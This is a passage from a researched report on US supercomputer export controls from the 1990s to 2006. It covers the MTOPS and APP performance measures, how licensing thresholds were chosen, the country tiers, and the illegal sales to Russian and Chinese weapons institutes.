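W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other processor. To count as a vector processor, a chip must have built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers (small, fast memory units) that each hold 64 or more numbers. Ordinary chips had short vector instructions for video and sound by then, but these did not qualify.

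The guide's worked example is a 2006 server with four AMD Opteron processors. Each runs at 2.6 gigahertz and completes two 64-bit operations per cycle.

- R = 2.6 billion × 2 = 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 teraflops.
- With the weight for ordinary processors, each one contributes 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT.
- The server scores 4 × 0.00156 = 0.00624 WT.

An eight-processor NEC SX-8, a vector machine, scores 0.1152 WT, about 18 times as much as the Opteron server. The old formula, CTP, gives a ratio of only six, with about 16,250 MTOPS for the server and 98,000 for the SX-8, counting only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic in the Opterons and only the vector units in the SX-8. By CTP, this ordinary server also exceeds the two 10,000-MTOPS machines sold to China in 1998.

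The table uses the guide's figures for these and some larger systems.

| System | Processors | Peak, teraflops | Weight | APP, WT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron server | 4 | 0.021 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| 256 Opteron servers linked by Ethernet | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3 (Opteron processors) | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 1.60 |
| SGI Altix 3700 | 64 | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| NEC SX-8 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

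The SX-8 and the Altix get nearly the same score, although the Altix has more than three times the peak speed. According to the guide, the 0.9 weight reflects the share of peak speed that vector machines had reached on relevant applications. But because the formula has only two weights, it gives a machine the same score regardless of the program it runs, as CTP did.

The Cray XT3 and the Ethernet cluster have the same number of processors and the same peak performance, but the Cray scores 256 times as high. Under both formulas, exporters added up the performance of processors only if specially designed hardware connected them. A cluster on a standard commercial network scored no higher than its fastest computer.

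Unlike CTP, APP did not discount added processors, which made it cruder in that respect. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors scored exactly four times as high as one with 1,024, though few programs would run four times as fast on it. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that critics thought a teraflops measure would only replace one kind of relative speed with another.

The advisory committee that devised APP included computer manufacturers, who benefited from a low weight on the ordinary processors in most of their products. Their interest does not make the weight wrong, but a design with a low weight could still be suitable for nuclear weapons work. IBM's BlueGene/L, a massively parallel machine, also got a weight of 0.3, and Livermore used the largest BlueGene/L for weapons simulation.

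APP suited this kind of simulation better than CTP had because it counted only high-precision arithmetic, but this made it a worse measure for other purposes. Sun's T2000 server, whose eight processor cores shared one floating-point unit, scored 0.00011 WT, less than a tenth of the score of a single Opteron processor, even though it could do plenty of whole-number work. A chip that cannot process 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is with shorter ones. The later controls on AI chips use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP).

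## How the licensing threshold was chosen and why it kept rising

Officials had to choose a performance score above which exporting a computer required a licence. For countries such as China, the United States raised this threshold from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, doubling it about every 13 months on average.

The early thresholds were based on machines that everyone already regarded as supercomputers. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 megaflops, which Goodman and colleagues say was the peak speed of the Cray-1, by then a twelve-year-old design. The 1991 agreement with Japan set the threshold at 195 MTOPS, and within two years some engineering workstations had exceeded it. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS that September.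 According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Japan objected and would accept no more than 1,500, which became the threshold in February 1994.

Goodman and colleagues complained that the government tended to put off each review until industry pressure had built up. Government and industry then argued over the threshold without good data or an agreed way to choose it. In their 1995 study, done in about three months ahead of new talks with Japan, Goodman and colleagues tried to supply a method that officials could repeat every year.

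### The lower and upper bounds

The study looked for a range of MTOPS figures in which all three premises of the policy held, because a workable limit has to fall within that range. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer. A limit below it makes a good deal of work for exporters and officials and denies the buyer very little. The upper bound is the least computing power that will run the next group of important military applications. A limit above it lets buyers get computers that can run those applications.

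The lower bound for the threshold was the speed of the fastest uncontrollable machine on the Western market or of the fastest machine that countries of concern could build or buy elsewhere, whichever was higher. By 1995 the Western machine was faster. India's Param 8600 had a peak of 1.5 gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second) with 64 processors, and China's Galaxy-II reached 0.4 gigaflops, but ordinary American servers had overtaken most if not all such projects.

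Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree. A computer is harder to control if it is small, several years old, cheap in its basic version, easy to expand, widely sold or sold through dealers. Silicon Graphics' Challenge servers had most of these properties. Several thousand were in use, many sold through dealers. In March 1994 a related model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. An owner could expand a machine of this type by switching it off, inserting more processor boards and restarting it. The company was confident that it knew where nearly all its machines were, but it could not know how many processors each one now contained.

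The study assumed that a model can no longer be controlled about two years after it first ships, when owners begin to replace it and a second-hand market develops. This made short-term forecasts possible, because the machines that would set the bound in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995.

To find the upper bound, the researchers drew on interviews and a Defense Department database and plotted the minimum computing performance needed by about 600 research, design and testing applications. Many needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so no feasible limit could affect them. Above the lower bound, the applications formed two clusters. The first began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included acoustic sensor design, radar imaging and infrared tracking from ships. The second, from about 10,000 to 15,000 MTOPS, included military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear blasts by countries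 with test data.

The table sets the study's forecasts for the lower bound against these two clusters.

| Year | Lower bound, MTOPS | Applications from about 7,000 | Applications from about 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | Controllable | Controllable |
| 1996 | 4,800 | Controllable | Controllable |
| 1997 | 7,600 | Partly beyond control | Controllable |
| Before 2000 | More than 16,000 | Beyond control | Beyond control |

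In mid-1995, a workable limit was anywhere between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. A government that wanted to control everything it could would choose the bottom of the range, but that limit would be out of date within about a year. A limit of 7,000 would last through 1996 and give up control of very few additional applications. A higher limit would also give up control of the radar and sensor work for little commercial gain, since manufacturers had sold only a few dozen machines at about that level, at several million dollars each.

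Once the lower bound passes a cluster of applications, a threshold set below that cluster no longer stops anyone from getting the computers those applications need. Officials then have to give up on controlling those applications and look for the next cluster up. If no important application remains above the lower bound, the first premise fails. The third premise fails if the fastest computers in the world are barely faster than the uncontrollable ones. In either case, no threshold will work. Goodman and colleagues thought this was still some way off in 1995, when there were at least 250 installations above the lower bound.

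A limit chosen this way almost has to rise, because the lower bound goes up with each generation of computers. Meanwhile, the minimum computing power needed for any given application stays the same or falls as programmers find better methods. New, more demanding applications can be a reason to keep controlling the fastest machines, but they cannot reduce the lower bound.

The study found that essentially all the basic nuclear applications could already run on computers below the level of control, and concluded that neither they nor codebreaking could still legitimately justify the policy. Blast simulation was an exception, but the study forecast that it too would be beyond the reach of the controls before 2000. The remaining case for the limits depended increasingly on conventional military uses.

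These dates depend on the two-year assumption. Workstation makers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales in its first two years, so Goodman and colleagues conceded that some models might become uncontrollable after only one year. In that case, a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would start to become obsolete in 1996, the year it was likely to take effect.

### The 1996 limits and GAO's criticism

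In January 1996 the government set two limits for tier 3, the group that included China and Russia. Civilian buyers could have computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but buyers connected with military or weapons work needed one from 2,000 MTOPS. The civilian limit follows the study closely. The military limit is less than half the study's lower bound, and officials could neither explain to GAO how they had chosen it nor produce any documents. A possible rationale appears in the study, which suggested that a low limit might help trigger closer review of individual sales.

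Under the new rules, the number of licences Commerce approved for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330, although the later count left out anything below 2,000 MTOPS. GAO cautioned that the new limits might not account for the whole change. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 of these computers and India 19, all without individual licences. But Commerce had refused few sales under the old rules either, denying one application in fiscal year 1995.

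GAO's main objection in 1998 was that the study called these machines uncontrollable without empirical evidence. Its criteria were vague. For instance, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. The study also said the cost of preventing leaks was no longer tolerable, but didn't estimate it. GAO thought a realistic finding would need data, an estimate of enforcement costs and a comparison with alternatives, such as different licensing procedures.

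By GAO's count, 3,967 American machines were exported between January 1996 and September 1997, of which 268 had ratings from 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS and 329 had higher ones. If tracking becomes difficult at 200 units, there were already too many of these machines to track easily, but if it takes several thousand, there were not. The ratings also describe the computers as shipped, and some owners could have expanded smaller models to the same level. The export record is therefore compatible with either view, which supports GAO's complaint that the criteria were too loose to test.

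The study's other major gap was the lack of a threat assessment. The government had asked for an analysis of what countries of concern could do with the computers, but the study covered only American military uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not gather the foreign data systematically. A former Defense Department official said the department had not made an assessment because nobody had asked it to.

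The upper bound is particularly uncertain because it reflects what American engineers needed for American projects. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that scientists with poor hardware may compensate with better algorithms, which would lower the requirement. If Russian or Chinese designers could do the same work with 4,000 MTOPS, there was already no workable range for that application in 1995.

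The Defense Department replied that it had considered the risks and that the study was one of many sources. GAO examined all four sources the agencies named and found that officials had consistently cited only the study in announcements, briefings and testimony. However, the National Security Council refused GAO access to the analyses behind the final decision, which may have contained better evidence.

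### Foreign availability and American machines abroad

A control achieves little if the buyer can go to a foreign seller. The Export Administration Act calls this foreign availability, which exists when the buyer can get comparable goods without restriction from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

By this test, GAO found little to justify higher limits in 1998. Only three Japanese companies competed with American manufacturers worldwide. Two of them reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and the third gave figures only by region. One German company had made a few tier 3 sales, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had their own export controls. American manufacturers could not name any tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign rival.

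The larger tier 3 countries had not caught up by themselves either. American officials believed that China's Galaxy and Dawning computers ran at about 2,500 MTOPS. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS Galaxy, but the officials could not confirm it. They estimated that India's Param machines ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, and an Energy Department official said that Russia had never built anything faster than that. All three countries relied at least partly on American processors or technology.

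The Commerce Department dismissed foreign availability as a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in open global markets, and preferred to speak of worldwide availability. It said that tens of thousands or even millions of computers, from any manufacturer, were already installed, and that a licence rule could not stop some of them from reaching the wrong buyers. GAO asked for documents supporting the figure of millions and received none. It also pointed out that Commerce, in its annual report that March, had called setting controls above foreign availability "the key to effective export controls".

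GAO and Commerce were partly answering different questions. GAO's findings are good evidence that Japanese or European competitors would not have undercut a strict American limit, but much weaker evidence about whether American machines could reach tier 3 through other countries. Of the computers exported between January 1996 and September 1997, 72 percent went to tier 1, mostly close allies whose buyers needed no licence. German officials told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on the resale of unlicensed machines. Commerce had identified resale as a plausible route to tier 3 but had not measured how many machines were diverted that way, and GAO could not establish whether improper resales had taken place.

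The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US government body, added that the United States was itself helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Each time the government raised the limit because powerful computers were widely available, American companies could sell more of them abroad, which would strengthen the case for the next increase.

By its 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the Stanford group was struggling to find applications that strongly met all three premises. But it also supported changing the procedure so that officials would rate each computer by the highest performance its owner could raise it to. As GAO interpreted it, this change would make some "uncontrollable" machines controllable again. If so, the licensing rules were part of the problem.

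### Adding processors and linking computers

Because exporters rated machines as shipped, a buyer could add processors later and exceed the limit. The manufacturer might never find out, since some designs no longer required its help to upgrade.

GAO asked the agencies whether any country of concern had expanded an American computer in violation of the rules, and they provided no evidence that one had. The known violations of the time, such as the 17 computers that a company illegally sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, concerned who bought the computers. But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because American officials who visited an exported computer usually established only that it was there, and an owner who had added processors had little reason to report it.

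GAO recommended that the government study two remedies: licensing computers by their maximum configuration, and physically modifying those bound for tier 3 so that owners could not expand them. In 1998, it found no sign that the government had reviewed either.

Clusters posed a more basic difficulty because they could be built entirely from ordinary workstations, a commercial network and free software from the internet. Goodman and colleagues accepted in 1995 that governments could not control most clusters, but they chose not to use clusters to set the lower bound. The networks of the time were ten to a hundred times worse than the internal links of an integrated parallel computer, in delay or in the amount of data they could carry.

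Clusters did very well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as analysing many images, but badly on weather models and on large systems of equations in which the processors constantly exchange results. In most cases the study reviewed, adding machines sped up a program reasonably well up to a total of 8 or 12, but few programs gained much from more. A weapons simulation that passes data between neighbouring blocks of its grid after every time step resembles the problems that clusters handled badly, though the study did not report a test of one.

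By 2001 official opinion had shifted. GAO's Susan Westin told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that other countries' growing ability to build clusters had made the existing controls ineffective at keeping high-performance computing from military users (*High Performance Computer Export Controls*, 2001). At the same hearing, Senator Robert Bennett described a plan by Juno, an internet provider, to borrow its subscribers' idle home computers, which the company thought might together outperform any supercomputer in the world. Such a network would suit problems that divide into independent parts, but it would be close to useless for problems whose parts depend on each other at every step.

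### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

The table gives the limits for tier 3 countries such as China. For the years before the tiers existed, it gives the general definition of a supercomputer. Until 1996, the listed figure was the point at which special safeguards began, but smaller computers could still need an ordinary licence.

| Announced | Military and weapons-related buyers, MTOPS | Civilian buyers, MTOPS | Main basis for the figure |
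|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 | Agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | Compromise with Japan |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | Stanford study, at least for the civilian limit |
| July 1999 | 6,500, from early 2000 | 12,300 | Expected four- and eight-processor Pentium computers |
| February 2000 | 12,500, from August 2000 | 20,000 | Manufacturers' production plans |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Manufacturers' production plans |
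| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Forecast of what clusters could achieve |
| January 2002 | 190,000, from March 2002 | 190,000, from March 2002 | Servers with 32 Itanium processors |
| April 2006 | New measure | New measure | Adjusted peak performance replaces MTOPS |

Goodman and colleagues had asked for a review at least every twelve months, but three and a half years passed before the 1999 increase. By then mass-market processors were catching up with the limits. A desktop computer with a Pentium III chip was rated at about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to sell chips rated above 5,000 the following year. Exporting a small business server with several of those chips to a civilian buyer in China would have required a licence.

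*U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that companies had lobbied for months, arguing that foreign manufacturers could exceed the American limits simply by combining processors. They persuaded Republican members of Congress, including Senate majority leader Trent Lott, to write to the president. Christopher Cox, whose committee had just accused China of exploiting the 1996 rules, also spoke in support of the industry's needs. The administration held back the decision to avoid partisan attacks and announced it on 1 July, little more than a month after the Cox Report came out.

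The Defense Department won some concessions. Deputy secretary John Hamre said it had insisted on keeping a separate limit for military buyers and had refused to let the limits rise automatically with the market. The separate limit lasted about another year. The government never formally adopted automatic increases, but the White House promised reviews every six months. Officials would ask manufacturers which processors they planned to produce over roughly the next half-year, then set the limit based on how powerful computers with those processors would be. They did this to keep the rules from lagging behind the products, but it also meant that the limit could rise before the machines that justified it were on sale anywhere.

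Parts were another reason for raising the limits. By February 2000, GAO reported, American companies could send processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China and Russia, along with most other components for four- and eight-processor computers. Under the formula for shared memory, eight such processors in one machine would score

3,500 + 7 × (0.75 × 3,500) = 21,875 MTOPS

This is more than the 20,000 that a civilian buyer could then import in a complete computer. The buyer would still have to assemble the parts and make the machine work reliably, but a much lower limit on complete computers would have been hard to justify while the parts could be exported freely.

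For the increase to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, the Defense Department switched to a projection of what tier 3 countries could achieve with clusters by the end of that year. GAO's staff told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that they had not examined the model's assumptions in detail. Clusters had improved since 1995, but the Stanford study had advised against basing the threshold on them, because doing so treats a cluster as equal to an integrated computer of the same rating. An integrated 85,000-MTOPS machine could be considerably more useful for tightly connected problems than the cluster used to justify its release.

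The pace also irritated allies. The Wassenaar Arrangement had only recently accepted a limit of 28,000 MTOPS when the United States told its members about a limit of 85,000. State Department officials reported some concern among them. Senator Fred Thompson, who had discussed the matter with some of these allies the year before, said they saw the United States as always pushing for looser limits. He thought it did so purely for competitive advantage.

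In his last days in office, Clinton wanted to end hardware controls altogether. His administration proposed relying more on software controls, although nobody had yet worked out what those would be. The 1997 law prevented him from ending hardware controls, and he urged his successor to seek its repeal. In May 2003, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. While the law remained in place, raising the threshold was the easiest way for a president to exempt more computers from licensing. The Bush administration did so in 2002, reportedly because of Intel's new Itanium chip. The new limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the performance of a popular server with 32 Itanium processors.

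The immediate commercial stakes were fairly small. Tier 3 countries received only 5.5 percent of the high-performance computers that American companies exported in 1996 and 1997. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million worth of computers and components to China, about 3 percent of its exports in that category. Manufacturers were more worried about future sales and losing the revenue that paid for research. According to Senator Bennett, Hamre had at first firmly opposed exporting such computers, but changed his mind because he feared that American forces might one day depend on foreign suppliers. A GAO analyst called the worry legitimate but noted that the Pentagon was already moving towards mass-market computers, which would eventually be available from many countries.

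The civilian limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1998 to 190,000 in 2004, but relative to ordinary desktop computers it stayed about the same or at most doubled. In 1998 a Pentium II desktop was rated at about 408 MTOPS, so the limit equalled about 17 of them. In 2004 new desktops ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the limit equalled 16 to 32. The limit for military buyers loosened more, from about five desktops to the same 16 to 32.

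Faster desktop computers did not change how much computing power a weapons calculation required. The Cox Committee thought machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS useful for two-dimensional weapons modelling. In early 1999 a military buyer in China needed a licence for any machine in that range, but by late 2000 no machine in it required one. GAO's list of military applications put nuclear blast simulation at 10,457 to 21,125 MTOPS, with the upper figure matching the rating of a 16-processor Cray C90. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS was above that range too. Only complete three-dimensional modelling, which the committee had estimated would need at least a million MTOPS, was still well above the limit when the government stopped using MTOPS in 2006.

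In his report on the 1999 increase, the president conceded that the computers newly freed from licensing had significant military uses and would need controls if they were not so widely available. The justification therefore depended on availability. GAO agreed that fast computers and their parts were becoming easier to get, but it could not judge whether they had become "uncontrollable" at the particular levels the president chose, because no law or regulation defined the word.

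## Screening buyers by country, institution and stated use

The limits of 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS applied only to some buyers. Under the rules of January 1996, the need for a licence depended on the computer's rating, the country it was going to and, for countries such as Russia and China, who would run it and why. Such screening lets a government loosen controls on sales to harmless customers while refusing weapons laboratories, provided someone can distinguish between them.

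### Four tiers of countries

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) divided countries into four "computer tiers". The table combines the rule's limits with country counts from GAO.

| Tier | Countries | Examples | Ratings that needed a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | 106 | South Korea, Hong Kong, Brazil, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
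| 3 | 50 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | 7 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | Nearly all computers |

The bureau expected to approve most licences for tier 2 and for civilian buyers in tier 3, and to refuse most for tier 4. Officials would decide sales to military buyers in tier 3 case by case, considering the buyer's role in weapons work, its country's ties to other governments of concern, and whether the computer would serve one purpose or several.

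According to GAO, officials used six criteria to assign countries to tiers:

1. Evidence of continuing programmes that worried the United States, including weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them.
2. Membership of international agreements on non-proliferation and export control, or adherence to them.
3. The quality of the country's own export controls, and the risk that goods sent there would be diverted.
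4. Overall relations with the United States.
5. Any United Nations sanctions against the country.
6. The country's past record with export licences.

These criteria cover different dangers, since a country might use a computer for weapons itself or carelessly let one pass to somebody else. Israel went into tier 3 despite its friendly relations with the United States. The Defense Department's assessment of proliferation records ranked China at the highest level of risk, but China also went into tier 3 because tier 4 was for countries that the State Department considered sponsors of terrorism. Every country had to be assigned to a tier, and Andorra and Vanuatu got the same limits as Russia. The published rule listed Laos in both tier 2 and tier 3.

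Hong Kong's place in tier 2 was a more serious problem. A buyer there could import a computer of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a licence, although the territory was due to return to China in July 1997. The rules prohibited unauthorised resale to China, but the United States could enforce them only if it learned of the resale.

### How exporters came to screen their own customers

The 1996 rule gives the example of a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation bound for India. The exporter could ship it without applying for a licence if the customer and intended use were civilian, but needed a licence if it was going to a missile laboratory. No official looked at the sale beforehand, so the exporter had to decide whether a licence was required. For every computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more, the exporter also had to record the buyer, any intermediaries and the stated use.

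The change made violations harder to prove. Before 1996, American companies could send high-performance computers without an individual licence only to Japan, so an unlicensed shipment anywhere else was itself evidence of an offence. Afterwards, the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter had wrongly claimed the exemption and had known, or had reason to know, that the buyer did military or weapons work. The regulations counted awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials could infer that awareness if a company had deliberately ignored the facts or avoided learning them. Investigators still had to find out what the company's staff had known.

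Companies applied for 125 licences in fiscal year 1997, down from 459 in 1995. Commerce approved only 42 of the 125 and refused six, and the other 77 were withdrawn. By GAO's count, almost 96 percent of the high-performance computers exported in the first two years or so of the new system went without a licence. The companies selling the computers, which earned money only if the sale went ahead, therefore did nearly all the screening.

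Some officials and industry representatives told GAO that exporters lacked the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones in some tier 3 countries, especially China. The Commerce Department published a list of warning signs and invited companies to ask about doubtful customers. It could also publish the names of institutions that needed a licence, but before June 1997 it had named only two, Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Bharat Electronics in India. Diamond reports in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that the department added 13 more on 30 June, in China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Reinsch said the department had not named more because doing so could expose intelligence sources and methods.

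The companies' records did not always show who had the computers. One manufacturer told GAO that it sold through several resellers but had reported only one intermediary. Another collected statements of intended use from its resellers instead of the final customers, and listed the end use of several sales as "resale". Better records were possible, since a third manufacturer's contracts required resellers to identify final customers and obtain statements from them.

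### Sales to two Russian weapons laboratories

In September 1996 Silicon Graphics shipped four servers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories, without applying for a licence. Each was rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, which was within the civilian limit but more than twice the limit for a weapons laboratory. Officials recognised the danger of such sales when companies did apply. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* notes that at almost the same time the White House turned down applications from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell similar machines to Russian weapons designers.

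The United States learned of the delivery from the buyer when Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced in early 1997 that his ministry had bought American computers and would use them to maintain its nuclear weapons. Silicon Graphics (1997) responded that it had shipped them "on the understanding that they would be used for environmental research". Its chief executive, Edward McCracken, admitted serious errors of judgement but said the company had been naive and not recognised the customer, which used the name All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics.

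This was a weak excuse. Johnston reports that the Commerce Department's own 1995 directory of Russian defence businesses listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design centre, and that the institute's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. A basic check would have identified the buyer without secret intelligence. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project told Congress that exporter screening was a "dishonor system" because it rewarded companies for looking away.

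The case took more than six years to resolve. In its charges, the Bureau of Export Administration (2001) listed the unlicensed shipment and the company's knowledge as separate violations, so it evidently thought it could seek a civil penalty for the shipment alone. According to *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003), a collection of export enforcement cases, Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies on 6 January 2003 and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine. The company paid another $182,000 in civil penalties, which also covered illegal exports to Israel. The bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, barred the company from exporting to Russia for three years but suspended the ban provided it committed no further violations there.

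IBM's Russian subsidiary knew its customer was Arzamas-16, the other main weapons laboratory. It began negotiating with the laboratory's agents in early 1995, and in February 1996 it applied for a licence to sell one model of its RS/6000 computer. The Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998) reports that the subsidiary then sold the laboratory 16 RS/6000s of a different model in September and another in November, through two Russian companies. The sales brought in $2.1 million.

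*IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reports that the subsidiary deceived IBM headquarters by saying the machines were for oil-field research. One of the subsidiary's own employees later installed at least 16 of them at the weapons laboratory. A Commerce official said that after the government refused the licence, the subsidiary hid the sales through a series of manoeuvres in five countries. But the refusal came only in mid-October, after the first 16 sales, so the company may have expected it or decided not to wait.

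On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts. It admitted having reason to believe the laboratory would use the computers for work on nuclear explosives, according to the Justice Department release in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998). The $8.5 million criminal fine was the legal maximum and about four times the revenue from the sales. Prosecutors found no wrongdoing by the parent company.

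Russia refused to return the 16 computers and said it did not know where the seventeenth was. A Russian embassy spokesman told Miller that officials believed they had bought the equipment legally but were willing to discuss it.

The two cases also cast doubt on the official export figures. Reinsch told Congress in 1997 that companies had exported 1,100 supercomputers between January 1996 and March 1997, eight of them to Russia. Yet the guilty pleas covered 21 machines at two Russian laboratories, nearly all delivered in 1996. Some of the difference may come from how officials counted systems or from machines rated below 2,000 MTOPS. Even so, figures based on exporters' reports were unlikely to include sales that an exporter was trying to hide.

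### The Sun computer in Changsha

The third known failure involved a reseller. On 26 December 1996 Automated Systems, a Hong Kong company that sold computers for the American manufacturer Sun Microsystems, sold a server to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The server changed hands again before delivery, and in March 1997 it went directly to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology. When Sun asked about the customer in June, Automated Systems described an educational institute in "Wuhan Province". Wuhan is a city in Hubei Province, and Changsha is in neighbouring Hunan.

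A Commerce enforcement official asked the American embassy in Beijing to look into the Changsha institute and told Sun what he learned. Sun then began trying to recover the machine. China's trade ministry first told the embassy that the institute had no military ties. It later said that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, reportedly part of the commission in charge of China's defence industry, and that Sun had known of the company's military ties. The ministry also said that the statements of end use were entirely fictitious and that the institute did not exist. The Commerce Department later treated the institute as real, and as a military user that taught missile and rocket technology.

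Secretary of State Madeleine Albright raised the matter with China's foreign minister in June. A State Department spokesman, quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy, said China considered the purchase legal but understood American concerns. The computer arrived back in the United States on 6 November 1997.

Reinsch said the system worked, because the government's safeguards had detected the diversion. The Washington Examiner's *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* replied that officials had discovered it only after congressional committees asked them to investigate. On either account, officials discovered the diversion after the machine was delivered, and its return depended on China's cooperation.

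In December 2003 Sun and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $291,000 to settle charges over this sale and others, including one to the Egyptian army. Automated Systems paid $22,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003) also accused Sun of altering a certificate about an end user and submitting the false version in response to a subpoena.

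### The law of November 1997

The House of Representatives reacted before any of these cases had reached court. On 19 June 1997 it voted 332 to 88 to return the screening of tier 3 buyers to the government, through an amendment to the annual defence bill by Floyd Spence, a Republican, and Ron Dellums, a Democrat. The Senate rejected a similar proposal and voted 72 to 17 to keep the existing system while GAO studied it. The final bill kept the House's approach. Samuel Berger, the president's national security adviser, had threatened a veto, but the White House backed down and Clinton signed the bill on 18 November.

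Under the law's new procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce then had 24 hours to forward the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days of the notice, the company needed a licence. If none objected, it could ship a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer.

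Commerce also had to check every such computer after delivery and explain to Congress each year why it had missed any. A sale did not require the agencies' approval, but they now had a chance to stop it based on intelligence that the exporter could not see.

Congress also slowed future relaxations of the controls. Before raising the 2,000-MTOPS level, the president had to send Congress a report on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security, and then wait 180 days. To remove a country from tier 3, he had to wait 120 days. He could not remove Russia or China, because the law kept every recognised nuclear-weapon state outside NATO in that tier. A separate clause kept India, Israel and Pakistan there, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

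The 180-day wait was long for a fast-moving market. Clinton reported a new level of 6,500 MTOPS to Congress on 26 July 1999, but it could not take effect for these notices until late January 2000. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

### The ten-day review in practice

Reinsch called the requirements "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally", according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*. He expected them to waste the time of the few staff available for checks abroad, overload the intelligence agencies and help foreign manufacturers. Mitchel Wallerstein of the Defense Department warned that the requirements would limit the president's flexibility and could harm the computer industry. Companies objected to losing the freedom they had gained in 1995.

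The administration first tried to carry out the law in January 1998, when the Commerce Department drafted rules under which foreign buyers would report on their own use of the computers. Johnston quotes a computer executive who called the idea "wacko", and Milhollin said the department was treating supercomputers like blenders and fishing rods, which come with a little card to fill in and send back.

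Supporters of the law told a 1999 U.S. House of Representatives hearing that it had not shut down exports but only let the government review them. Early figures support them. In the first nine months of 1998, exporters gave notice of 434 computers for China alone, compared with 123 sent there without a licence in all of 1997. The Commerce Department report *High Performance Computers* shows that in fiscal year 1998 the department ruled on only 11 licence applications that arose from objections to a notice, approving eight and refusing three. But the few sales that drew an objection could face serious delays, because tier 3 licences routinely took more than 90 days.

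The small number of objections could mean that nearly all the buyers were harmless, or that the reviewers knew too little about them. A Defense Department study in November 1998 gave some reason to suspect the second. The department assumed a buyer was legitimate if it had no information about them. According to the study, this was probably right in most cases, but there was no way to verify that computers were not reaching users of concern. The study also expressed doubt that ten days was enough to check whether exporters and foreign buyers had supplied accurate and complete information.

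The study described two ways around the review. A foreign buyer could appoint an American company to send the notice and ship the computer. That company, which might know nothing about the end use, would vouch for it only as far as it knew. A buyer could also give notice of a system below the 7,000-MTOPS limit and later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS each, which required no further notice.

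The review would probably have stopped the sale to Chelyabinsk-70, since the government already knew what the institute did. It would have been less useful against IBM's subsidiary, which had lied to its own headquarters and could have told officials the same story about oil research. In the Sun case, officials might have received a notice that named the Chinese Academy of Sciences rather than the institute that took delivery.

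The procedure also relied on exporters to send the notices. The Bureau of Export Administration later charged Silicon Graphics with shipping a computer to China in October 1998 without notice or a licence, while the company was still under investigation for the Chelyabinsk-70 sale. The bureau also charged it with shipping another from its Swiss factory to the United Arab Emirates two days later, again without notice.

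## Checking how a computer is used after delivery

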